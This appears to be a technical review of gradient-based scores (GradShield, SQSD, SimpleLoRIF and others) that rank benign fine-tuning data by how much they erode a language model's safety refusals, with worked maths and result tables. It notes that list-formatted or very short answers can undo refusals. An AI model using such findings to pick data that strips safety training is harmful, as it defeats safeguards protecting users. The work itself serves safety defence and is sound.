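An example with two weights shows how much this can change a ranking. Suppose the harmful anchor is (1, 0) and the safe anchor is (0.8, 0.6). They are fairly similar, as one would expect of two answers to the same request.

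| Training example | Gradient | Similarity to harmful anchor | Similarity to safe anchor | Bidirectional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.936 | 0.024 |
| B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, a refusal | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

The one-sided score, which uses only the harmful anchor, ranks A as most dangerous and B as least. But A is almost as similar to the safe anchor (0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936), so training on it would make harmful answers and refusals more probable by nearly the same amount. B would make only the harmful answer more probable, and the bidirectional score ranks it first. C has the same gradient as the safe anchor, so training on it should strengthen refusals, yet the one-sided score ranks it above B. The gradient methods in DATE-LM made this kind of error when they gave high scores to refusals on harmful topics.

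Real similarities are much smaller than these because gradients with billions of entries are usually almost perpendicular. He and colleagues report an average similarity to the harmful gradients of 0.05 for lists and about −0.04 for random selections. The ranking therefore depends on small differences, and the choice of anchors can matter a lot. He and colleagues took all their default harmful anchors from one category because they suspected that mixing categories would make the average noisier.

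Other researchers have implemented this score in slightly different ways. Reddy and colleagues build both anchor sets from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that has safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. Wang and colleagues use two safe sets and subtract the similarity to each in full:

$$s(z)=\langle g(z),g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe1}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\text{safe2}}\rangle.$$

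The shared part does not cancel in this version, because the formula adds it once and subtracts it twice. If both safe anchors were (0.8, 0.6), example A would score −0.912 instead of 0.024, while B would still score 0.6. Any example that resembles the anchors in topic or style, but not in whether it complies, would look protective. A poor result for this version is therefore weaker evidence against He and colleagues' formula, which subtracts only once.

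### Rescaling the gradients

An inner product equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so raw gradients favour short answers, which tend to have longer gradients. Wang and colleagues traced this pattern to the loss, which they average over the answer's tokens. The first token is hard to predict because the answer could begin in many ways. The token that ends a short answer is also improbable, since the model has mostly learned from longer answers. These high losses raise the average more in a short answer because it has fewer other tokens. For example, a four-token answer with losses of 6, 1, 1 and 6 averages 3.5, while a 100-token answer with one loss of 6 and 99 losses of 1 averages 1.05. In Dolly, Wang and colleagues found average losses between 2 and 12 for answers of 4 to 9 tokens, and mostly between 1 and 4 for longer ones.

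Gradient length can vary widely between examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,000 Dolly examples into three groups by gradient length, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The group with the longest gradients had an average gradient length of 16.77 and an average answer length of 11.5 tokens. The group with the shortest gradients had averages of 1.35 and 201.7 tokens. If a harmful anchor has length 1, a typical short answer with a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to it would therefore score 0.168, while a typical long answer with a similarity of 0.1 would score 0.135.

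Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction. He et al. do this for the whole gradient, and Wang et al. do it separately for each weight matrix's part.

However, rescaling omits part of the Taylor calculation. A longer gradient moves the weights further in a step of plain gradient descent, and it contributes more to the average within a batch. The rescaled score measures the effect per unit of movement, not the total effect. This is reasonable if most of the extra length comes from examples ending earlier than the model predicts, which has little to do with safety, but it would be a mistake if examples with long gradients were the main cause of safety loss.

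Rescaling can also change the balance between the two sets of anchors. The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71. The gradients of near-identical refusals should be similar, so their average should keep most of its length, while the average for ten different harmful answers would be shorter. The safe anchor could then have more influence on the ranking than the harmful one, unless the researcher also rescales the averages.

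### Why only the first ten tokens?

He and colleagues compute the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer:

$$\ell_{10}(z;\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{10}\log p(a_t\mid u,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta),$$

where $u$ is the instruction and $a_t$ the answer's $t$-th token. Their reason is that the opening usually settles whether the model will refuse. A refusal starts with something like "I cannot fulfill", while a helpful reply might start with "1." and the first step. The rest of a harmful answer mostly concerns the subject, such as how a particular lock works, and its gradient would reflect that subject as much as the decision to comply.

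He et al. suggest that this could also explain why training on harmless lists is risky. It may teach the model to open its replies with "1. The first step is" instead of an apology, even when the request is harmful. If so, a score based on the openings of replies would be well suited to finding these lists.

The cut-off also makes answers of different lengths more comparable, since every answer of at least ten tokens contributes exactly ten. But the score ignores everything after the tenth token. Two answers that both begin "Here are some ideas for you to consider" would get similar scores, even if one went on to give detailed instructions and the other a warning. Partly for this reason, Reddy and colleagues use the whole document.

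### Scores based on gradient size

Some methods do without anchors altogether. Setting $z'=z$ in the Taylor formula gives the self-influence of an example:

$$\text{SI}(z)=\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rangle=\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Self-influence multiplied by the learning rate estimates how much one training step on an example lowers the loss on that same example. It tends to be large when the model assigns the answer a low probability. Self-Inf-N, a 2025 method by Guan and colleagues, uses self-influence to find outliers in benign data, on the theory that outliers damage safety the most. The formula has no term for harm or refusal, so whether the score predicts safety loss depends entirely on whether that theory is right.

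Self-influence has the same bias towards short answers as raw inner products, and squaring the length makes it worse. Self-Inf-N therefore adds a term for the length of the answer, $|a|$ tokens. As Wang and colleagues give it, the score is

$$\text{Self-Inf-N}(z)=\log(\text{SI}(z)+1)+\log(|a|+1).$$

The averages from Bach and colleagues give an idea of how well the correction works. An example with a gradient length of 16.77 and an answer of 11.5 tokens has about 154 times the self-influence of one with a gradient length of 1.35 and an answer of 201.7 tokens. Their Self-Inf-N scores are 8.2 and 6.3, so the correction greatly narrows the gap, but the example with the shorter answer still ranks higher.

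Bach and colleagues also use gradient size, but to choose which examples to keep during training. They start from earlier evidence that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their behaviour before safety training. They propose that the examples with the largest gradients cause most of this drift, because those are the examples on which the safety-trained model disagrees most with the desired answer. Their method has four steps for each batch:

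1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean. About 68% remain.
2. Compute the length of each remaining example's gradient.
3. Find the median length.
4. Train on the examples closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

In a batch of ten examples, seven might pass the first step, with gradient lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 11 and 17. The median is 4, and the method trains on the two examples with lengths 3 and 4. It drops the examples with the smallest gradients as well as the largest because the model learns less about the new task from them, although Bach and colleagues found them even safer. Because the method selects examples during training, it can compute gradients from the current weights instead of the starting ones. Selecting examples this way takes about 51% more computation.

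It isn't clear that large gradients cause safety loss for the reason Bach and colleagues give. They found many classification tasks and short factual questions in Dolly's large-gradient group, but in Zhang and colleagues' ranking of the same dataset, classification tasks dominated the low-risk examples.

Bach and colleagues also tested whether large gradients point from the safety-trained weights towards the weights before that training. Among the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most in parts of the final layer, gradient length had a modest positive correlation with similarity to this direction (0.18 to 0.41 in their main results). They read this as tentative support for their theory. But their formula uses the gradient itself, and a training step moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive similarity, taken literally, means that training moves the weights away from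 their earlier values. Either the formula omits a minus sign or the result counts against the theory. This doesn't affect the selection method, which uses only the gradient's length.

### SQSD: directions learned by fine-tuning

Bidirectional anchoring represents harm by the average gradient of ten answers. Wang and colleagues replace this average with the weight changes from whole training runs. Starting from a safety-trained model $\theta_0$, they make two new models:

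- To get $\theta_{\text{danger}}$, they fine-tune on 3,000 unsafe examples from one of two datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails.
- To get $\theta_{\text{safety}}$, they train on about 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones.

The danger direction is $V_{\text{danger}}=\theta_{\text{danger}}-\theta_0$, and the safety direction is $V_{\text{safety}}=\theta_{\text{safety}}-\theta_0$. To check them, Wang and colleagues added multiples of each direction to the original weights. Adding the danger direction made all three models less safe. Adding the safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 safer, but didn't consistently improve Llama 2's safety, which was already very high.

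They then estimate how one step on an example would change the model. With LoRA, the trainable weights are the small matrices $A$ and $B$, so the change to each full weight matrix is approximately

$$\Delta W(z)\approx B\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,A,$$

where $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the gradient steps for the two small matrices. The approximation leaves out $\Delta B\,\Delta A$, which is tiny because it multiplies one small step by another. SQSD compares this change with the two directions and adds up the results over all the matrices $m$:

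$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m\Big[\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z),V_{\text{danger},m}\big)-\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z),V_{\text{safety},m}\big)\Big].$$

Each matrix counts equally, even if the example would barely change it. A high score means the example moves the weights more towards the dangerous model than towards the safe one.

Wang and colleagues use another Taylor expansion to explain what SQSD measures. For any target model, before rescaling,

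$$(\theta'-\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{target}}-\theta)\approx\eta\,\big[\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z;\theta_{\text{target}})\big].$$

So a step on $z$ moves the weights towards the target model if that model already finds the answer in $z$ more probable. Taking the dangerous model as the target and subtracting the same expression for the safe one gives

$$\eta\,\big[\ell(z;\theta_{\text{safety}})-\ell(z;\theta_{\text{danger}})\big].$$

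This suggests a simpler score. Once the two models exist, a researcher could compare their losses on each training example directly, without a backward pass. The result wouldn't match SQSD exactly, because SQSD rescales the updates and the Taylor expansion is rough over a change as large as the 3,750 training steps behind the danger direction. But if the direct comparison ranked data equally well, the useful part of SQSD would be the two extra models, not the gradients. Wang and colleagues don't include the direct comparison among their baselines.

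The choice of starting weights makes SQSD more complicated. Wang and colleagues argue that the same step can have very different effects on safety at different points in training, so they look for points where safety is especially sensitive. For the danger term, they fine-tune the model on 5,000 benign examples as a pilot run, save it every 150 steps, and calculate how fast safety falls as the weights move along the danger direction:

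$$\text{DS}(t)=\frac{\text{Safety}(\theta_{t+150})-\text{Safety}(\theta_t)}{\langle\theta_{t+150}-\theta_t,\hat V_{\text{danger}}\rangle},$$

where $\hat V_{\text{danger}}$ is the danger direction scaled to length 1. They prefer the checkpoint with the most negative value. For Qwen3-8B this was step 5,850 of 6,250, so the model that scores the data has almost finished a fine-tuning run of its own. For the safety term, they start from the original weights plus a fraction of the safety direction, between 0.2 and 0.5.

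In 3 of 12 settings, Wang and colleagues used the third or fourth most sensitive checkpoint. They say they did this when scores from the most sensitive one didn't consistently predict safety loss. The choice of checkpoint therefore depended partly on the outcome that SQSD is supposed to predict. Someone using SQSD on a new dataset wouldn't have that information unless they also ran the selection tests.

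### GradShield: the effect of leaving an example out

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model with and without it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, start from this idea. They define the harmfulness of example $z$ as

$$H^*(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta_{\text{without }z})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta_{\text{with }z})\big].$$

The averages are over random differences between training runs, such as the order of the data. A positive value means that leaving out $z$ makes the finished model safer. This definition suits a filter better than the fall in loss on a harmful answer, because it covers the whole training run and measures safety directly. But computing it for 10,000 examples would take 10,001 training runs, or several times that many to average out the randomness.

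Hu and colleagues therefore derive an approximation. Suppose that training takes $n$ steps and that $z$ comes up at one of them. Up to that point, the runs with and without $z$ are identical. The step on $z$ then changes safety by an amount proportional to $\eta$, which a Taylor expansion gives as an inner product. After that, the two models differ slightly, so every later step affects their safety slightly differently. Each of these differences is of order $\eta^2$, and there are at most $n$ of them. The result is

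$$H^*(z)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,q}\big\langle G(\nabla\ell(z;\theta)),\nabla S(q;\theta)\big\rangle+O(n\eta^2).$$

Here $q$ is a harmful test prompt, $S$ is a measure of safety that has a gradient, and $G$ turns the raw gradient into the step the training algorithm would take. The average is over the weights the model passes through during training.

The error term is small compared with the main term only if $n\eta$ is small. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, training takes about 410 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, so $n\eta$ is about 0.04. This is small, but the $O$ notation hides constants that depend on how large the gradients are and how quickly they change, and these constants could be large in a language model. The proof also assumes, without stating it, that the gradients change smoothly as the weights move. The theorem gives a good reason to try the score, but its accuracy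 has to be tested by experiment.

The version that Hu and colleagues actually use has two more shortcuts. It uses only the starting weights $\theta_0$ instead of averaging over training, and only one harmful prompt:

$$H(z)=\big\langle G(\nabla\ell(z;\theta_0)),\nabla S(q;\theta_0)\big\rangle.$$

They scored 500 examples with each of ten prompts to see whether one prompt was enough. Scores from a single prompt correlated at 0.92 with the average from the other nine. But 300 of the 500 examples came from harmful datasets, so much of this agreement could reflect the difference between harmful and benign data. The correlation is weaker evidence that different prompts would rank benign examples in the same order.

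The measure of safety also needs a stand-in, because ASR counts refusals and a count has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues look at the first token of the reply to the harmful prompt. They take the model's logit for "I", as in "I cannot", and subtract its logit for "Sure". A logit is the raw number that the model assigns to a possible next token before it converts these numbers to probabilities. The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

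$$S(q;\theta)=\log\frac{p(\text{I}\mid q;\theta)}{p(\text{Sure}\mid q;\theta)}.$$

They chose these tokens after watching three models during harmful fine-tuning. At the start, two of the models put "I" first for every harmful prompt and the third did so for about 85%. Within about 25 steps, "Sure" had replaced it.

Written this way, GradShield's score turns out to be a form of bidirectional anchoring. Let $\ell_{\text{Sure}}$ and $\ell_{\text{I}}$ be the losses on one-token answers to the prompt. Then $\nabla S=\nabla\ell_{\text{Sure}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{I}}$, and so

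$$H(z)=\langle G(\nabla\ell(z)),\nabla\ell_{\text{Sure}}\rangle-\langle G(\nabla\ell(z)),\nabla\ell_{\text{I}}\rangle.$$

GradShield's formula is nearly the same as that of He and colleagues, although the two groups started from different definitions of harm. GradShield uses a single request, with "Sure" as the harmful answer and "I" as the safe one, and treats the training example's gradient differently. These two anchor answers are one token long, whereas He and colleagues use the first ten tokens, but GradShield still uses the whole answer of the training example.

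Such a short anchor could cause mistakes. Training on a cover letter that begins "I am writing to apply" makes "I" a more likely first word, so the letter might look protective even though it has nothing to do with refusal. Hu and colleagues tested a related case by starting every harmful training answer with "I can help with this", and their filter still worked. They didn't test whether ordinary benign answers that start with "I" get misleadingly low scores.

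GradShield also includes a rule for deciding how much data to remove. The provider first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the model, then computes scores only if the model isn't safe enough. GradShield fits one or two bell curves to the scores, whichever describes them better. With one curve, it removes everything more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2% of the data if the scores follow that curve. With two curves, it removes everything above a cut-off between the two groups. The provider then trains and tests again, and adjusts the cut-off if necessary. Benign datasets may not split into two groups, in which case the rule would remove very little at first, even if moderately risky examples were common.

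### SimpleLoRIF: scoring a million examples

Storing full gradients for a large dataset is impractical because each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Reddy and colleagues designed SimpleLoRIF, a simplified version of LoRIF (low-rank influence functions), to reduce computation and storage enough to compute gradient scores for datasets as large as Tulu 3.

The first saving is random projection, which replaces a long vector with a much shorter one while roughly preserving inner products. For one layer, let $X$ hold the layer's inputs, with a row for each token, and let $D$ hold the gradients at its outputs. The layer's weight gradient is $D^{\top}X$. SimpleLoRIF multiplies $X$ and $D$ by fixed random matrices before combining them:

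$$M=(D\,P_{\text{out}})^{\top}(X\,P_{\text{in}}).$$

The projected gradient is a 32 × 32 matrix (1,024 numbers), and the program can compute it without building the full gradient. On average, the inner product of two projected gradients equals that of the original gradients, but each pair has some random error.

The second saving is rank-1 storage. SimpleLoRIF approximates $M$ by a column vector times a row vector, $M\approx uv^{\top}$, and keeps only $u$ and $v$. This takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. To compare two examples, it multiplies two small inner products for each layer $l$ and adds up the results:

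$$s(z,z')=\sum_l\big(u_l(z)\cdot u_l(z')\big)\big(v_l(z)\cdot v_l(z')\big).$$

For instance, let one example have $u=(1,2)$ and $v=(3,1)$, and another $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(1,1)$. The full matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matching entries of the two rank-1 matrices and adding the products gives 3 + 1 = 4. The short formula gives the same answer, 1 × 4 = 4. The formula is exact for rank-1 matrices, but storing a gradient as a rank-1 matrix keeps only its strongest pattern.

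The third saving is to use gradients from only the last four blocks, which shortens the backward pass because it starts at the output. With seven weight matrices per block, each example then needs about 1,800 stored numbers. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks based on speed and results on a maths task, not evidence about safety. LARF and DataShield instead use activations from the middle layers. The two choices don't necessarily conflict, but using only the last four blocks would miss any safety signal in the middle layers' gradients.

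LoRIF also corrects for the curvature of the loss, using the formula $g(z')^{\top}K^{-1}g(z)$, where $K$ describes how quickly the gradients change in each direction. SimpleLoRIF drops $K^{-1}$, leaving the plain inner product from the Taylor formula.

SimpleLoRIF uses 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF as its harmful examples. It groups them into clusters with similar gradients, compares each training example with the average of each cluster, and uses the closest match. This should help when harm takes several forms. For example, a harmless example might resemble harmful medical advice but not instructions for fraud, and an average over all unsafe answers could hide that resemblance.

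Unlike bidirectional anchoring, SimpleLoRIF doesn't subtract similarity to safe answers. In the two-weight example above, it would therefore rank the refusal above a more dangerous example, as the one-sided score did. Something similar seems to happen in practice. Reddy and colleagues remove 20% of Tulu 3 overall, but about 40% of two subsets that contain safety training data, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. One removed example is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Deleting such examples could make a model less safe, so any benefit from the filter has to outweigh that loss.

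Reddy and colleagues also depart from the Taylor calculation by computing all of SimpleLoRIF's gradients with Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, and using the resulting filter for larger models from several families. The score therefore describes a training step for Qwen3 0.6B rather than for any of the larger models.

### What each score needs

The table compares the inputs each score requires. "All" under layers means the method doesn't restrict the gradient to particular layers, although with LoRA the gradient may cover only the small trainable matrices.

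| Score | Anchors | Extra training runs | Layers | Tokens of the training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional anchoring (He and colleagues) | 10 harmful requests with harmful and safe answers | None | All | First 10 of the answer |
| Self-Inf-N | None | None | All | Whole answer |
| Median gradient size (Bach and colleagues) | None | None, but scoring continues during training | All | Whole answer |
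| SQSD (Wang and colleagues) | 3,000 unsafe examples and about 10,000 comparisons, used to train the two directions | Two for the directions and one pilot run | All, with equal weight for each matrix | Whole answer |
| GradShield (Hu and colleagues) | One harmful prompt, with "Sure" and "I" as answers | None for the score; one on the unfiltered data for the full procedure | All | Whole answer |
| SimpleLoRIF (Reddy and colleagues) | 43,469 unsafe answers | None | Last four blocks | Whole document |

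## What did the first comparison find?

The claim that gradients predict safety loss better than simpler scores comes from He and colleagues, who compared gradient matching with hidden-state similarity and random choice. The work was presented in a best-paper talk at a 2024 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and new methods are now usually compared with the gradient score. The same experiments include a simple word-matching baseline, although He and colleagues don't present it as one.

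### Results on three datasets

He and colleagues ran the selection test described earlier on Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K, with ten harmful anchors about illegal activities. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no fully harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-3.5 graded the replies. A reply needed 5 points to count towards ASR, and one that agreed to help but gave no details got only 2. An ASR of 66.5% therefore means the model gave detailed answers to about 346 harmful requests.

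The table shows the average ASR (%) over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The hidden-state results for GSM8K come without standard deviations.

| Training data | Random 100 | Highest gradient scores | Lowest gradient scores | Highest hidden-state similarity | Lowest hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.0 (8.6) | 66.5 (5.5) | 3.8 (1.3) | 71.0 (2.0) | – |
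| Dolly | 8.2 (5.0) | 53.3 (17.4) | 17.5 (12.0) | 31.8 (6.0) | – |
| GSM8K | 41.0 (17.5) | 53.4 (4.0) | 19.4 (16.0) | 18.3 | 47.3 |

The standard deviations for random selection include variation in the examples, because each run draws new ones. The runs for a given score all use the same 100 examples and differ only in the training seed, so the standard deviation of 5.5 points for gradient matching on Alpaca doesn't show how much the result would change with a slightly different selection.

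On Alpaca, the examples selected by either score did as much damage as openly harmful data. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave an ASR of 65.8%, about the same as the gradient selection and slightly less than the hidden-state selection. All three models refused only about 5% of requests by keyword scoring, so the differences in GPT rating probably reflect how complete the answers were rather than how often the models refused. One pass over all of Alpaca gave an ASR of only 34.6%, presumably because the other examples diluted the effect of the worst ones, although the full run also used larger batches.

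The two scores differed much more on Dolly. The gradient selection gave 53.3%, while the hidden-state selection gave 31.8%, below the 44.8% from training on the whole dataset. But the gradient score did worse at the safe end of the ranking. Its 100 lowest-scoring Dolly examples gave 17.5%, about twice the average for randomly chosen ones. That difference could be noise, but there is no sign that the examples ranked safest were safer than average.

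On GSM8K, the hidden-state ranking was backwards: the examples it ranked most dangerous gave 18.3% and those it ranked safest gave 47.3%. The gradient ranking was in the right order. Its top examples were only 12.4 points above random ones, which is less than the standard deviation of the random runs, while its bottom examples were 21.6 points below. For maths data, the gradient score seemed better at finding safe examples than unusually dangerous ones.

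He and colleagues also checked whether the low-scoring maths problems were still useful for learning maths. On 500 test problems, the model trained on them got 19.2% right, compared with 21.0% for both random and high-scoring problems. They concluded that their method can find data that remain helpful but do much less harm. However, the model already got 18.4% right before fine-tuning, so training on the low-scoring problems added about 4 correct answers, and training on each of the other sets added about 13. These gains are too small to show whether choosing safer data makes training less useful.

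The best-known figure from this work, an ASR above 70%, appears in the abstract and comes from hidden-state similarity on Alpaca. In their introduction, He, Xia and Henderson put it next to the 53.3% for Dolly, which comes from gradients. They give the better method's result for each dataset without saying that the methods differ. Reddy and colleagues later attributed the Alpaca figure to gradient selection, for which the correct figure is 66.5%.

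### The word-matching baseline

He and colleagues noticed lists and maths among the top examples, but the proportions differed between the two scores. The top Alpaca examples by hidden-state similarity were all lists and bullet points. The gradient selection was more varied. Of its 100 instructions, 45 asked for a list, and many others asked for several steps or items. Maths stood out when the harmful anchors came from hate speech instead of illegal activities, and 32 of the top 100 examples were calculations or unit conversions.

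The paper presents its keyword searches for lists and maths as a test of whether these formats were themselves harmful. The searches are also a lexical baseline, because they choose training examples by the words in their instructions, and they can be compared directly with the gradient score.

In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists. The table compares these results with the 13.0% for random examples. The last column shows each gain as a percentage of the gradient score's 53.5-point gain, which is 43.3 / 53.5 = 81% for the maths keywords.

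| Training examples from Alpaca | ASR, % | Gain over random, points | Share of the gradient score's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest hidden-state similarity | 71.0 (2.0) | 58.0 | 108% |
| Highest gradient scores | 66.5 (5.5) | 53.5 | 100% |
| Maths keywords | 56.3 (10.0) | 43.3 | 81% |
| Random examples rewritten as lists | 55.5 (5.4) | 42.5 | 79% |
| List keywords | 39.4 (7.0) | 26.4 | 49% |

Rewriting gives the clearest evidence about what causes the damage, because the instructions and the substance of the answers stay the same. It doesn't compete with the gradient score, since it isn't a way to choose data. Some of the changes were tiny. For an essay about the importance of voting, for example, He and colleagues put "1." in front of the first sentence. They write that rewriting doubled the ASR, but by their own figures the ASR more than quadrupled. The sample replies they print from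 models trained on the selected examples are also numbered lists, so these models may have learned to start with a list item instead of refusing.

This may also explain why the list keywords did less well than the rewritten answers. The search looks for lists in the instruction, but the damage seems to come from the format of the answer. Of the five list examples that He and colleagues print from this search, only one has a numbered answer. Each of the other answers is either words separated by commas or an ordinary sentence. A search for answers that begin with "1." would take no more computation and might find more dangerous examples, but they didn't try it.

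It is less clear why the maths keywords worked so well. They may select examples with short answers, since many calculations in Alpaca have a single number as the answer. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on random sets of 100 examples with different answer lengths. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model very harmful, although the test covered only one of the 11 categories in HEx-PHI. The resulting model also gave extremely short replies, such as the name of a drug with no explanation. Short answers can't explain everything, because GSM8K has worked solutions and training on random problems from it still gave an ASR of 41.0%.

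That GSM8K result modestly supports the maths rule. He and colleagues found the maths pattern in Alpaca, and applying it to the three datasets would have picked out GSM8K as the most dangerous. Random examples from GSM8K did give a much higher ASR than random examples from Alpaca or Dolly. But the results for maths data varied a lot between runs, and He and colleagues warn that the damage depends on which maths questions are drawn.

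Every example in GSM8K is a maths problem, so matching a word like "Calculate" does little to tell them apart. The gradient score still separated problems that gave 53.4% from problems that gave 19.4%, which is the best evidence in these experiments that gradients detect more than a simple format. Solution length or the number of steps might separate the same problems, but He and colleagues didn't test either.

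On Alpaca, their own selections led to a higher ASR than the keyword searches, which they took as evidence that the scores had detected harmful characteristics besides format. This is plausible for both scores. But hidden-state similarity had the larger lead over the keywords, so the result doesn't show that finding these characteristics requires gradients. They ran the keyword searches only on Alpaca, where they had noticed the patterns. About half of the gradient score's top Dolly examples had answers that started like a list, so a list search might have worked there too.

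A simple rule against lists probably would not work everywhere. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on clearly itemised Markdown answers can preserve or even improve safety, and that the effect varies between models. The difference might depend on how closely the answers match the model's usual style. Many chat models already write itemised Markdown, but they wouldn't normally put "1." in front of an essay.

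*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. In its experiments with questions from Dolly and Alpaca, models trained on their own answers ended up much less harmful than models trained on the datasets' answers. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the answers, although this experiment can't separate their content from their format. If familiarity is what matters, the same list could be harmless for one model and damaging for another. Word matching would give the list the same score for both models, while a score computed from the model could in principle differ between them.

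### Are gradients more consistent than hidden states?

He and colleagues concluded that gradient matching takes more computation but is "more stable and transferable across datasets" than hidden-state similarity. Their averages support this. The gradient score's top selections beat random choice by 53.5 points on Alpaca, 45.1 on Dolly and 12.4 on GSM8K. For hidden states, the differences were 58.0, 23.6 and −22.7. They offer the sensible explanation that hidden states don't measure how training would change the model.

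Alpaca slightly favours hidden states, so the case for gradients depends on Dolly and GSM8K, where the results are noisy. On Dolly, the gradient score led by 21.5 points, but its runs had a standard deviation of 17.4. A gradient run one standard deviation below its average would give 35.9%, which is lower than the 37.8% from a hidden-state run one standard deviation above its average. Averages over five runs are more reliable than single runs, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

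The GSM8K reversal is harder to judge because the hidden-state results have no standard deviations. The random GSM8K runs varied by 17.5 points and the lowest-scoring gradient runs by 16.0. If the hidden-state runs varied as much, a 29-point reversal would still be surprising. But one set of 100 examples from each end of the ranking isn't enough to show that hidden states generally rank maths data backwards.

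Even if both differences are real, they may not come from using gradients. As noted earlier, the gradient score subtracted similarity to safe examples and the hidden-state score did not. He and colleagues also tested a gradient score without the safe examples, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Score using only harmful examples | Alpaca, top 100 | Dolly, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 46.6 (17.2) | 4.9 (1.2) |
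| Hidden states | 71.0 (2.0) | 31.8 (6.0) |

When the scores were compared against only harmful examples, hidden states did better than gradients on both datasets, by 24.4 and 26.9 points. The gradient ranking of Dolly was backwards, since its lowest-scoring examples gave an ASR of 47.9%. Hidden states failed in the same way on GSM8K.

The advantage on Dolly therefore comes from combining gradients with safe examples, not from gradients alone. These experiments don't show whether adding safe examples would have improved the hidden-state score as much. LARF and DataShield do include safe examples, so they are better comparisons for the gradient score than the hidden-state version that He and colleagues tested.

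The two scores also used different parts of each answer, the first ten tokens for the gradient score and the last token for the hidden-state score. The hidden state at the end of an answer may mostly reflect the answer's overall format and topic. That would explain why hidden-state similarity worked well on Alpaca, where it picked out lists, and failed on GSM8K, where the solutions look alike. Using the hidden state near the start of the answer would have tested this.

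Later studies have retested parts of the comparison. Guan and colleagues reran the gradient score on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the official code but a different set of harmful requests, HEx-PHI. On a GPT-4 judge's scale from 1 to 5, averaged over three training runs, the examples selected by gradient score got 3.52 on Alpaca, compared with 1.13 for random examples, and 3.40 on Dolly, compared with 1.21. The standard deviation across the Dolly runs was 0.26, compared with 0.7 on a similar scale in the original runs. These results make it considerably more certain that the gradient score beats random choice on both datasets for this model.

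The first comparison doesn't settle whether gradients beat hidden states. Guan and colleagues accepted its conclusion without testing it, leaving out the hidden-state version because they considered the gradient version more stable across datasets. Wang and colleagues retested both versions on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two newer models, and found much weaker rankings on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

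## Do the rankings hold on newer models and other datasets?

The first comparison fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on only 100 examples at a time. Three groups have since recomputed the scores on newer open models and trained on 1,000 examples at a time. Gradient matching usually beat random choice in the studies that tested both. But its rankings were much less reliable than in the original experiments, and in one study they were close to useless. Hidden-state methods that use safe examples ranked the data better on average, and ready-made safety classifiers were also competitive.

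### Five subsets from top to bottom

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They scored Alpaca and Dolly separately for Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then trained a model on each of the five ranked subsets described earlier and tested it on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by category, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

The table shows the top-bottom gap in points. SQSD appears twice, once for each set of unsafe examples used to compute its danger direction (BeaverTails and Aegis). "Hidden-state similarity" is the original version, which uses only harmful examples.

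| Score | Qwen3, Dolly | Qwen3, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Dolly | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 2, Dolly | Llama 2, Alpaca | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (BeaverTails) | 68.7 | 47.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 44.9 | 29.8 | 55.3 |
| SQSD (Aegis) | 42.5 | 38.4 | 62.5 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 44.5 |
| Reward model | 54.4 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 44.4 | 18.2 | 43.8 |
| LARF | 83.1 | 11.8 | 50.2 | 59.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 33.8 |
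| Gradient matching | −12.2 | −3.5 | 39.6 | 6.4 | 10.5 | −0.7 | 6.7 |
| Self-Inf-N | 27.5 | −22.9 | −4.7 | 38.4 | 1.8 | −1.1 | 6.5 |
| Hidden-state similarity | −16.0 | 6.2 | 23.3 | −22.0 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 0.6 |

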